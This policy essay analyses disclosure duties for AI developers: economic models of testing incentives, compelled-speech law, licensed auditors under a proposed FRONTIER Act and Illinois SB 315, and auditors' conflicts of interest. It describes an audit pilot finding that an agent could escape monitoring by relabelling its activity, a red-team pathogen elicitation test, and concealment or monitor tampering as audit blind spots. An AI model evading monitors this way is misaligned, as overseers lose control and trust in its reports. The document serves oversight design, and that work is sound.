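More legal risk doesn't necessarily mean less information. Marinovic and Varas (2016, *No news is good news*) model companies that can face lawsuits for hiding bad news from investors. This risk leads them to disclose less good news, but Marinovic and Varas find that stricter law may still be an efficient way to get information to investors, particularly when the information is proprietary. Their model concerns financial markets, so it is weak evidence of how an AI developer would react to suits over physical harm.

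### Compelled speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people and companies speak. Courts review rules about commercial statements less strictly. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed a state to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in advertising, as long as the rule was reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. Later courts have applied the test beyond advertising, though they disagree about how far it extends. A developer could argue that a required report on catastrophic risk fails the test because it calls for a judgement on a contested question.

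Technology companies have already won with similar arguments. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California found that the state had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and extremism. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same court reached a similar conclusion about a duty to write reports on how online services might harm children. California pointed out that those reports would be confidential, but the court did not accept that this put them outside the First Amendment. A company might still find it harder to show harm from a confidential report than from a public one.

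Legislators can reduce the risk by asking for facts. A rule requiring developers to report the number of successful attempts, the model version, the method and its known limits would be easier to defend than one requiring them to say how likely their model is to cause a catastrophe. A developer that thinks the test is worthless should be free to say so in the same report.

Drug regulation offers a precedent for requiring companies to report adverse results before anyone has been hurt. Polinsky and Shavell cite a rule that requires written safety reports to the Food and Drug Administration when tests on laboratory animals suggest a significant risk to people in a drug trial. Those reports concern the company's own product, whereas the social media law concerned companies' views on other people's speech. A court might well treat a pathogen test more like the animal test, but the outcome would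 depend on the wording of the statute.

### Why a duty could reduce testing

If reporting a failure would hurt a developer enough, a duty to disclose adverse results could lead it to run fewer tests, since it can't disclose results it never obtained. The government, the public and the developer would then know less than before.

*Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) describes a seller that can test its product more easily than its customers can. Paradoxically, the seller will test and disclose the result unless the law makes disclosure mandatory. Without a duty, the unravelling argument applies: customers assume the worst about a silent seller, so it does best to test and publish. With an effective duty, customers assume that a silent seller has no result, because it would otherwise have to disclose it, so the seller no longer loses customers by not testing.

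Polinsky and Shavell make the model more realistic by assuming that tests cost money, and cost some companies more than others. As in Dye's model, if disclosure is voluntary, a company with a bad result can stay silent and look like one that never tested. If disclosure is mandatory, the company loses that option, so the test is worth less and fewer companies pay for it. Some still do, because a company that knows how risky its product is can set a more profitable price.

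The effect can be large. For example, a developer might earn 100 from an untested model, 105 if it discloses a pass, and 20 if it discloses a failure. The test costs 2, and the model has a 10% chance of failing. Outsiders can't see whether the developer ran the test, so a developer that hides a failure still earns 100.

| Rule | Earnings after a pass (90% chance) | Earnings after a failure (10% chance) | Average after paying for the test | Gain or loss from testing |
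|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer may hide failures | 105 | 100 | 102.5 | +2.5 |
| Developer must disclose failures | 105 | 20 | 94.5 | −5.5 |

Under the first rule, the developer runs the test because a pass brings in 5 more and a failure costs only the price of the test. Under the second, the developer skips the test and sells the model for 100, because a 10% chance of losing 80 outweighs a 90% chance of gaining 5.

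The duty also discourages testing by the developers that most need it. With the same earnings, a developer that may hide failures gains from testing as long as its chance of failure is below 60%, but one that must disclose them gains only if that chance is below about 3.5%. A company that is nearly certain its model is safe will still run the test, but one with serious doubts will not.

The example is harsher on mandatory disclosure than Polinsky and Shavell's model. In the example, a developer that must disclose failures earns 96.5 on average before subtracting the cost of the test, less than the 100 it earns from an untested model. In their model, customers expect an untested product to be of average risk, and test results always have some value to the company before subtracting the cost of the test. The example fits a market in which customers are complacent about untested models, or in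 which a disclosed failure brings lawsuits and political attention as well as lost sales. Both conditions seem plausible for AI.

The economists conclude that either rule can be better for society, and they found no simple condition that determines which. Mandatory disclosure lets customers see bad results and stops them from being too suspicious of companies that never tested. Voluntary disclosure leads to more tests, but companies publish only the good results from those extra tests. The extra tests are therefore a weak reason to prefer voluntary disclosure if the aim is to learn about dangerous models.

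A better reason for leaving disclosure to developers is that a developer that finds a failure in private can fix it. Polinsky and Shavell's model leaves this out, because its companies can't make a product safer after testing it. If a disclosure duty led the developer in the pathogen case to skip the test, it would release its AI model with a weakness nobody knew about. With discretion, it could find the weakness and repair the safeguard. But it might not repair it, because the people a pathogen would harm are mostly not its customers. Polinsky and Shavell's model leaves this out too, since it assumes that customers suffer the harm.

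Polinsky and Shavell also examine whether liability could replace a disclosure rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm its product causes, however careful it was. Customers then know they will be compensated, so it makes no difference whether disclosure is voluntary or mandatory. Under negligence, a company pays only if it was careless, and the economists find the same trade-off as with no liability. Ball relies on duties of reasonable care, which usually means negligence, so his preference for tort law doesn't remove the case for a disclosure duty.

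### Adding a duty to test

Supporters of disclosure can answer the testing argument by proposing that tests be required as well. Polinsky and Shavell accept that if a government could perfectly regulate how companies test their products, it should make them disclose what they find. In the example, the developer would run the test if it expected to pay more than 5.5 for skipping it, so if inspectors caught a quarter of the developers that skipped a required test, the fine would have to exceed 22.

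Regulators can't specify every useful test. Polinsky and Shavell point out that US rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and don't require them to test the durability of the brake cables. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but needn't measure how toxic the smoke is. An AI law could require developers to make 50 attempts to get a model's help with a pathogen, but it could not list every way of rewording a request. The duty to disclose would still discourage developers from running more tests than the law required.

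A second approach is to reduce what a developer loses by disclosing a failure. In the example, the developer would run the test even with a disclosure duty if it could still earn more than 75 after a failure. Confidential reporting might allow this by giving the developer time to fix the model before its customers heard about the problem. If the repair and the delay cost it 10, it would earn 90 after a failure and would gain 1.5 on average by testing. Arnold and Llerena suggest that laws could let companies anonymize and aggregate their reports, so that nobody suffers for finding a problem. A duty to publish every failure immediately would remove this protection.

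These models show how a duty could reduce testing, but not how many AI tests it would prevent. Drug companies run many trials despite having to report results, but they are a poor guide because they can't sell a new drug in the United States without running trials. The EU's AI Act similarly requires frontier developers that sell there to evaluate models with systemic risk. A new American disclosure duty would be unlikely to stop those tests, but it might discourage optional ones.

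American law requires sellers of most homes built before 1978 to tell buyers about any lead paint they know of, but it doesn't require them to check for it. An owner who suspects there is lead in the paint therefore has a reason not to find out before the sale. A developer that suspects its model can help with a pathogen would have the same reason not to test it if a law made it report dangerous capabilities but let it decide whether to look for them.

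## The case for reporting through licensed auditors

A third position on disclosure is that governments should hear about dangerous models from a qualified outsider as well as from the developer. The outsider would examine the developer's records and systems, interview its staff, and send its findings to officials. One attraction of this approach is that a developer gains less by avoiding a test if somebody else can run it. In the pathogen case, the developer could still repair the safeguard before release, but it would no longer decide alone whether 6 successes in 50 attempts mattered.

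### What an auditor can add

A duty to report adverse results might give officials little more than a number. To make sense of "6 in 50", they would need to know whether the developer sells the version the evaluators tested, whether another filter would have blocked the answers, and whether the developer got worse results when it ran the test in other ways. Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more information can't settle such questions, because many of the details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. An auditor with access to the developer's records can answer these questions without making the details public.

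An auditor can also report that a developer never ran a test. Developers with bad results could then no longer pretend to have no results, as they do in Dye's model. A developer that chose not to test for a danger would also have to expect officials to find out.

An auditor that works with several companies can compare them, notice a weakness they share and pass on a fix that worked elsewhere. A government agency could do this too, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough specialists, or adapt quickly enough to new kinds of model. They propose that private auditors do most of the work while governments set minimum standards and punish negligence, roughly as in financial auditing. They also see an advantage in spreading power over AI oversight among several institutions.

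Deployers could also benefit. The hospital chain in the earlier example can't repeat the pathogen test or inspect the developer's safeguards. A credible audit would give the chain and other customers a shared assessment to rely on, so they wouldn't each have to investigate the same model.

There is some evidence that outsiders find problems that a developer's staff have missed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes a pilot in March 2026 in which one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic, attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. The system covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so an agent could avoid monitoring altogether by changing a single setting to relabel its activity. METR also found a bug that left some agents' calls unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours. One pilot at a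 company that volunteered can't show how often audits would find such flaws. But a voluntary system may miss the companies that most need scrutiny, because developers may prefer to invite evaluators when they expect good results.

Many of the people making this case have an interest in it. *Frontier AI Auditing* has co-authors who work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would have more work and influence if governments required outside assessment. Another co-author is Dean Ball, whose draft statute would leave developers far more discretion, though authorship did not mean endorsing every claim.

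### Four levels of assurance

An audit can mean anything from a few weeks of testing to permanent surveillance of a company's data centres. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions. A high level does not mean the company is safe, because an auditor could be very confident that its safeguards are terrible.

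| Level | Length and access | What an auditor can detect | What it can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one model and a little internal information | Dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; key systems, samples of test logs, records of decisions and staff interviews | Sloppy practice; selective use of favourable results | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
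| AAL-3, high | Years; all models, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several audit teams, checks on hardware and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

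Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with significant investment. The cost estimates are very uncertain, but a million-dollar audit would cost 0.2% of the annual revenue of a company at the $500 million threshold in the state laws, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to AAL-2.

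The levels matter because an auditor doing a less thorough audit may investigate the wrong question about an adverse result. An AAL-1 auditor could repeat the pathogen test and confirm that the safeguard sometimes fails, but would largely have to trust the company about everything else. An AAL-2 auditor could reproduce a sample of the developer's tests and check whether the company had run five versions and reported the best one. The auditor would also check that the model it tested was the one customers use.

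Even an accurate finding about one model can mislead people about its developer. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error". The developer might have a well-guarded public chatbot and an internal version with no filters. It might loosen a filter after the audit, or connect a safe model to tools that make it dangerous. It might protect its public service well but store the model's weights carelessly, so that a thief could run the model without any safeguards. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors state the conditions on which each conclusion depends, and downgrade or withdraw the conclusion when those conditions change.

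### The FRONTIER bill

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill pending in the U.S. House of Representatives, would turn much of this into law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four cosponsors on 23 July, a week after Hugging Face announced the breach.

The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license independent verification organizations (IVOs). Each "very large" frontier developer would have to hire an IVO to assess it continuously. A developer counts as very large if, over the previous three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion developing AI, so the duty would probably cover only a handful of companies.

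The IVO would assess whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The assessment would cover released models and those that only the developer's staff use. The developer would have to give the IVO timely access to the unredacted records, systems and staff it reasonably needs. The IVO would have to describe in its report any material limit the developer imposed on that access.

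The IVO would set its own reporting schedule but would have to report at least once every six months. It would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. Each report would describe the IVO's methods, any weaknesses it found and the corrections it recommends. The lead assessor would certify that the report leaves out nothing material. The IVO would also have to send a supplemental report if new information changed its conclusions. The table gives the deadlines for both kinds of report.

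| Step | Regular report | Supplemental report |
|---|---|---|
| The IVO reports to the Under Secretary and the developer | At least every six months | Within 7 days of determining that an earlier conclusion no longer holds |
| The developer tells the IVO how it will respond | Within 14 days of receiving the report | Within 7 days of receiving the report |
| The IVO tells the developer whether that response is adequate | Within 7 more days | Within 7 more days |
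| The developer sends the IVO's opinion to the Under Secretary | Within 30 days of receiving the report | Within 21 days of receiving the report |

Suppose an IVO reported in March that a developer's safeguards were acceptable. In April, its biology specialists get detailed help with a pathogen in 6 of 50 attempts. They spend ten days checking the answers, and on 20 April the IVO decides that its March conclusion no longer holds. It must report this to the Under Secretary and the developer by 27 April. If both sides use all the time they are allowed, the developer must describe its planned repair to the IVO by 4 May, the IVO must tell the developer by 11 May whether the repair is good enough, and the developer must pass that opinion to the Under Secretary by 18 May.

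The simultaneous report is the bill's best feature for adverse results. Officials would learn of the weakness on the same day as the developer's executives, before the company could redact the report or argue that the finding doesn't matter. But the bill doesn't regulate drafts, so a developer might still see one in advance and press for changes. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors but have their objections recorded, so readers could see what they disputed.

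The IVO sends its opinion on the repair to the developer, which must then pass it on to officials. A developer could not lawfully hide an unfavourable opinion, but officials might wait more than a week to learn that the proposed repair would not work. They could ask for the supporting material sooner, because the bill entitles the Under Secretary to the unredacted report and the evidence behind it on request. It would be simpler for the IVO to send the opinion to the developer and officials at the same time, as it does with the report.

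The seven-day limit for a supplemental report also begins only when the IVO reaches a conclusion. The bill sets no deadline for finishing an investigation, so an IVO that wanted to avoid upsetting a client could keep investigating. The bill does let the Under Secretary demand an extra assessment at any time to check earlier findings, see whether repairs worked or examine a significant change in risk. This power would help if officials had heard of a problem from another source, such as an employee.

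If the IVO determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The pathogen result might not qualify. The model can give detailed help, but officials would want to know whether the help works and whether anyone outside the company can get it.

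The public would see the regular reports, with redactions, within 30 days, but the bill does not require the developer to publish supplemental reports. A hospital that had read the favourable March report might keep relying on it in May, even though the IVO and the government both knew it was out of date. At a minimum, the bill should make the developer mark the earlier report as withdrawn.

### What developers would still report themselves

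The bill would keep the developer's own duties to report and in some respects make them broader than those in the state laws. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, would have to publish the results of its catastrophic risk assessments when it released a model. It could redact the published version but would have to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. In the pathogen case, officials could read the full text of whatever the developer published, but the developer would still write it.

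Developers would also have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, as in New York and Illinois. Unlike the states' definitions, the bill's includes loss of control of a model or unauthorized access to its weights, even if nobody gets hurt. The Hugging Face breach could well have counted as a loss of control, a term the bill does not define. Deception during a test designed to elicit it still would not count as a critical safety incident.

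An adverse result that harms nobody is not an incident under this definition. Large developers would have to send the Under Secretary quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, but these might leave out dangers from customers' use of a model after release. The IVO may be the government's only source of information about such dangers before the model is released.

### When the developer gets the report first

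The bill would require a separate compliance audit every year to check whether developers follow their own frameworks. This requirement would apply to very large frontier developers and to "large" ones, those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. The auditor would give its report to the developer, which would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the Under Secretary and the Attorney General.

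Illinois has enacted much the same arrangement in SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first law to mandate independent safety audits of frontier AI. The duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

| | FRONTIER: IVO assessment | FRONTIER: compliance audit | Illinois SB 315: compliance audit |
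|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Are the developer's safeguards adequate? | Does the developer follow its framework? | Does the developer meet the law's framework requirements? |
| Frequency | At least every six months | Every year | Every year |
| Who gets the report first | The government and the developer together | The developer | The developer |
| What the auditor or developer must send the government | The IVO's full report | A redacted copy within 30 days; the Under Secretary should also get an unredacted one | A redacted copy within 30 days |

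There are sensible reasons to give the developer the report first. The report may contain a factual mistake, a trade secret or the wording of a successful attack, and many compliance findings can wait a month. If an auditor finds that a committee failed to keep proper minutes, for example, the state gains little by hearing about it immediately.

Other findings are more urgent. An auditor might discover that the developer skipped the biology test its framework requires and released the model anyway. Under the Illinois timetable, the developer could spend 30 days deciding how to describe this and what to redact before the state received its copy. According to Morrison Foerster, the developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is deployed and for five years afterwards, so the evidence should survive for a later case. But officials need the report sooner if they want to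 prevent harm.

The FRONTIER bill is unclear about whether the Under Secretary receives unredacted audit reports. Its clause on compliance audits gives the Under Secretary only a redacted report, even on request, but its general rule on redactions requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it redacts for publication. The sensible reading is that the Under Secretary gets both versions, while the Attorney General gets only the redacted one. Congress could clarify this by having the auditor send the full report directly to the Under Secretary.

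The FRONTIER bill would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, so if Congress passed it, Illinois's audit requirement might never take effect. Illinois will let developers follow federal rules instead of its own only if those rules also require independent audits.

### What embedded evaluators may publish

Until the audit duties take effect, an outsider's right to report depends mostly on its contract with the developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* sets out four options for publication:

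- **Nothing.** The public does not learn that the assessment took place.
- **A statement.** The evaluator discloses the developer's name and the purpose and dates of its work, but no findings.
- **A summary.** The evaluator publishes its main findings and recommendations, and the limits on its access, without the detailed evidence.
- **A detailed report.** The evaluator also publishes its methods, evidence and unresolved questions.

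Even when a contract promises a summary or a detailed report, an exit clause can let the developer block the findings, as long as the evaluator can still disclose the purpose and dates of its work. The paper acknowledges that such a clause could persuade more companies to take part. But the clause also lets them withhold adverse findings, so the public might learn only why and when the evaluation took place.

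Readers might still learn something from a blocked report. In the unravelling argument, people assume the worst about a company that is known to have a result and won't publish it. If customers knew that METR had spent three months at a developer and that the developer had blocked the report, they would suspect bad news. They would draw that conclusion only if they also knew that the contract promised a report. Even then, they could not tell whether the problem was a dangerous model, an embarrassing memo or a trade secret, and would not know what precautions to take.

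The terms on which evaluators can publish varied in two earlier investigations. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided non-public information and let METR publish without their approval, though METR removed some supporting context without marking each omission. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the project's scope and terms. Such omissions and redactions can remove evidence that would persuade a sceptical reader, even if the evaluator fully controls the report's wording.

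The paper recommends detailed public reports at least once a quarter. Developers could redact sensitive information within narrow limits, but could not remove a finding for being unfavourable. Evaluators would say whether the redactions affected their conclusions. The developer would also publish its response to the recommendations. This would help outsiders, who Casper and his co-authors found often can't tell whether a company has acted on an adverse finding.

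Publishing a report is a poor way to alert a government to an urgent danger, because the developer needs time to review it and remove anything that would help an attacker. For exceptional cases, such as an imminent threat to safety, the paper suggests that evaluators could send officials a largely unredacted report. It notes that this may be hard to arrange while assessments are voluntary, since companies may refuse to host evaluators who can report them. A statute could solve this by requiring every contract to give the evaluator a right to report to the government. The developer could then negotiate over what the public sees, but it could not stop officials from receiving an adverse result.

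### Too few auditors

The simplest objection is that there aren't enough qualified people. Freedman estimates that there are a few dozen evaluation organizations worldwide, including groups that specialize in one kind of risk. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI after the breach but spent six. They still had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and they could not question the model involved. A permanent assessment of a whole company will be hard to staff if investigators struggled that much with one incident.

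The FRONTIER bill partly allows for this by limiting IVO assessments to the largest companies. If five companies each needed eight full-time specialists, the work would take 40 people, which seems manageable. An IVO could also subcontract the biology or security work, though it would remain responsible for the result. But the annual compliance audits would cover more companies and draw on some of the same people.

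The bill sets its timetable less carefully. Companies that already qualify as very large would have to hire an IVO within a year of the first licence going to an IVO with capacity for a client. Licensing one IVO that could serve only a single company would therefore start the one-year deadline for all of them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the number and capacity of IVOs, but the deadline wouldn't depend on its findings. Companies rushing to meet the deadline might then hire weak auditors, and the government would receive reports it could not trust.

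Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, including graduate students, as auditors because they already have many of the necessary technical skills. They also want an accreditation system that would let people without a full credential do narrower technical work. Both would take time, so a legislator who wanted reports sooner could start with the few companies whose models pose the greatest risk and add others as the supply of auditors grew.

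### Checklists and audits that never test a model

An audit can become a routine in which the auditor works through a checklist and the company learns how to pass. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose financial auditors failed to prevent disaster. AI makes the problem worse because standards often take years to update, while models change within months. A checklist written for chatbots might not cover 1,200 agents communicating through an unsanctioned message board.

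Compliance audits are especially prone to this because the developer writes the framework that the auditor checks. SaferAI's researchers found vague phrases such as "as appropriate" in developers' frameworks. A company that promises to bring in outside experts "as appropriate" can hardly fail an audit of that promise. In the pathogen case, an auditor could report full compliance without mentioning the 6 successes.

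The IVO assessment avoids part of this problem because the IVO has to judge whether the framework is good enough. But the standard is vague. The bill treats risk mitigation as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. One IVO might decide that a 12% success rate with a pathogen is unacceptable, while another might think the model's contribution to medicine justifies it. The second IVO might not list the result as a weakness in its report, though it would have to certify that it had omitted nothing material. An IVO can therefore leave out adverse results, which is a good reason to keep the developer's own duty to report.

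Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" to guard against poor audits. This non-profit body would set standards under government supervision. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, or hire a second team to repeat an audit with the same access and see whether it reached the same conclusion. They take the idea from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to oversee the auditors of listed companies.

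The most serious weakness is that an auditor may never test the model, since neither compliance audit expressly requires it. The FRONTIER bill defines an IVO's assessment as a review of the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and "mitigation of detected risks". An IVO could do much of this by reading documents and interviewing staff, and it might approve sound procedures without discovering dangers the developer had missed. METR found the gap in Anthropic's monitoring by attacking the system, and it described some of the vulnerabilities as "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure.

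The Under Secretary could correct this by regulation, because the bill lets the office set minimum requirements for assessments. Each IVO would also have to submit its methods before it got a licence. The rules could require an IVO to rerun a random sample of the developer's dangerous-capability tests and add tests the developer had not seen. Even AAL-1, the least demanding of the four levels, includes the auditor's own tests for dangerous capabilities. Rerunning the 50 pathogen attempts would add an afternoon to a year-long assessment.

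## Whether evaluators' conflicts should be disclosed or forbidden

An outside evaluator or auditor is useful only if it will report bad news about a company that pays it, gives it access or employs its friends. Most have some such tie, because developers control access to the models and few people know how to test them. Legislators can forbid a tie, make the evaluator disclose it, or change who chooses and pays the evaluator so that the tie matters less. Disclosure is usually the least burdensome option, but it mostly helps recipients who can check a suspicious result themselves.

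### The ties between evaluators and developers

The most obvious conflict comes from payment. An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees may worry that an alarming report will lose it the next contract. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that many assessors are small, which makes them vulnerable to this dependence, and that research on financial auditing has found that auditors are biased towards what managers want to hear. According to its *Featured Research*, METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments. It also declines donations made by employees of frontier companies or at their direction.

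METR still depends on developers for access to models that the public can't use, and it doesn't pay for all the computing power it uses. In a disclosure that NPR quotes, METR said these benefits give it an incentive to keep up "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

An evaluator's other business with a developer can give it a stronger reason to soften its findings than the evaluation fee does. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from Accenture would work inside the company. Accenture also works with a different part of Anthropic to get businesses to adopt Anthropic's AI tools. If the evaluation brought in $2 million a year and the other work $200 million, Accenture would risk losing far more than the evaluation fee by offending Anthropic. When NPR asked about this, Accenture pointed to the two companies' press releases, where neither company mentions the potential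 conflict. Anthropic didn't respond. There is no evidence that the other work has affected Accenture's findings, but the arrangement resembles Arthur Andersen's with Enron. Andersen earned millions from consulting for Enron while auditing its accounts, and Koivula and Tlaie write that it ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client.

Investments can bias a finding in either direction. Evaluators who used to work for a developer may own shares in it that they can't sell yet, which gives them a reason to play down a problem. In the pathogen case, one of the two evaluators owned shares in a rival and therefore stood to gain from a bad result.

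Personal ties are common because the field is small. METR disclosed that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that some people directly involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with company employees. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reported for Axios that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. His position would still matter in any later investigation of OpenAI.

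People also move between developers and evaluators. Curi mentions an Anthropic employee who left to work at METR. Someone who has just left a developer may go easy on former colleagues, and an evaluator who hopes to work for one may avoid antagonizing it. But former employees know where a company's weak points are. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers.

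The last kind of conflict is ideological. Critics have singled out some evaluators, including individuals at METR, for their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated AI as a possible catastrophe. Critics presumably worry that evaluators who expect disaster will read ambiguous results as proof of danger, or that donors who share this view will reward alarming reports. METR replies that it takes no funding from frontier labs. AI companies and safety officials add that the research community has always been close-knit, and that people from the labs are well suited to testing models. None of these replies addresses the concern that evaluators' or donors' beliefs could bias the findings.

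The criticism about beliefs deserves an answer, but nobody can staff an evaluation with people who have no opinion on whether AI is dangerous, and a sceptic could misread an ambiguous result too. This criticism and the one about company ties imply opposite biases, since a fear of catastrophe would make METR's reports too alarming, while dependence on access would make them too gentle. There is no reason to assume that these biases cancel out. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports, and it told NPR that it balances "required skills and potential bias".

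### What the laws forbid and what they make auditors report

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act don't regulate evaluators' conflicts. They require large developers to describe how they use third parties. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* describes this as a policy commitment in the developer's own words, not a duty to hire an auditor. Illinois's SB 315, the federal FRONTIER bill and California's AB 1405 do have conflict rules for auditors. AB 1405 became law in September 2026 and, from 2029, will cover audits that check whether AI systems comply with state law.

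The table follows the Illinois General Assembly's text of SB 315, the U.S. House of Representatives' text of the FRONTIER bill, and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), which reproduces the enacted version.

| | SB 315, and compliance audits under FRONTIER | IVO assessments under FRONTIER | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial interests | Neither the auditor nor the developer may have one in the other | Regulations would define conflicts | Forbidden if they would reasonably be expected to impair independence |
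| Payment | Allowed, but not if it depends on the results | Regulations would make IVOs report their funding and revenue | "Reasonable compensation" allowed |
| Other business or personal ties | No express ban | Left to regulations | Same test as for financial interests |
| Auditing one's own work | No express ban | Left to regulations | Forbidden |
| Recent employees of the developer | No bar | IVOs must check their own staff and leaders | Barred for 12 months if they had a material role in what the audit covers |
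| Later jobs with the developer | No bar | Left to regulations | No seeking or accepting a job during the audit; no bar afterwards |
| Conflicts in the auditor's report | Those of the staff involved, and the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts | A signed statement that the IVO has none | No requirement |

The Illinois ban is narrower than it looks because the act doesn't define "financial interest". Shares in the developer clearly count, but a contract to promote the developer's products might not, so a firm in Accenture's position might qualify as an auditor. The audit report might not reveal the contract either, because the act requires the auditor to list the conflicts of the people who worked on the audit but not those of the firm that employs them. A consultancy could describe its procedure for managing conflicts without disclosing its own largest conflict. The compliance audits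 in the FRONTIER bill have the same gap, and legislators could close it by adding the words "or of the third party itself".

The Illinois ban also doesn't cover shares in a rival, because it applies only to what the auditor and the developer own in each other. The auditor would have to report any such shares that a member of the audit team owned.

The FRONTIER bill is stricter about IVOs. To get a licence, an applicant would have to demonstrate independence from the AI industry as a whole, and it would lose the licence if a material change compromised that independence. Its subcontractors would have to meet the same conflict rules. The Government Accountability Office's annual report on IVOs would also cover their independence and threats to it.

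The bill leaves the definition of a conflict to regulations, and each IVO would have to certify that it is "free from conflicts of interest" under that definition. If the definition covered friendships and past jobs, few qualified organizations could sign. If it covered only shares and fees, an IVO could certify that it had no conflicts even if its lead assessor had worked for the developer the year before. Readers would learn more from a short list of the remaining ties, as in the compliance audits. The developer could redact some of that list, since the bill lets it remove details from an IVO's report that would clearly invade someone's privacy.

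AB 1405 has the broadest ban but requires the least disclosure. An auditor must refuse a job if any financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. That could well cover Accenture's other work and shares in a rival. But the auditor makes this judgement itself and doesn't have to tell anyone about the ties it decided were harmless. The report goes to the company under audit. The state's public register will list each auditor's name, certifications and procedures but not its conflicts. State-licensed accountants and accountancy firms can follow their profession's independence rules instead.

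The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025) describes an earlier version that would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The enacted law lets an auditor start negotiating as soon as the audit is over. This weakens the law, because an auditor who hopes for a job offer can write a lenient report and negotiate afterward without breaking the rule. The 12-month bar on former employees remains, so California restricts movement from developers to auditors more than movement the other way.

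None of these laws requires anyone to send conflict information to deployers. In Illinois, a hospital could read the published audit reports. These may be redacted for matters such as trade secrets and security, but the redactions shouldn't normally cover an auditor's conflicts. Under AB 1405, the hospital would see the report only if the developer chose to share it. All three sets of rules cover only people who audit a developer's practices or safeguards, so the two evaluators in the pathogen case could sell their four-day test without disclosing the shares to anyone. Some evaluators answer questions about conflicts under the voluntary AEF-1 standard.

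### What happens when advisers disclose a conflict

Disclosing a conflict seems harmless at worst, because the recipient can then discount the finding. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this with jars of coins. Participants acting as estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned money for guessing its value accurately. Before guessing, they got a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar more closely.

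Some advisers earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate. Others earned more when the guess was too high, which gave them a conflict of interest. The researchers told some estimators about this conflict but not others, and advisers knew whether their estimator would find out.

Advisers with no conflict suggested about $16.50 on average. Advisers with a conflict suggested about $20 when it was hidden and about $24 when it was disclosed to the estimator. Estimators guessed about $6 below the advice when they knew of the conflict, compared with a little over $3 when they didn't, but the larger discount didn't offset the roughly $4 that disclosure had led advisers to add. Estimators earned less with disclosure than without it, while advisers earned more.

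Cain and his co-authors offer two explanations. An adviser who expects the listener to discount a suggestion can exaggerate to compensate. An adviser may also feel less guilty about giving biased advice once the listener has been warned. Either could happen in AI evaluation. For example, an evaluator that has disclosed its dependence on a developer might feel freer to soften an unfavorable finding because readers have been warned.

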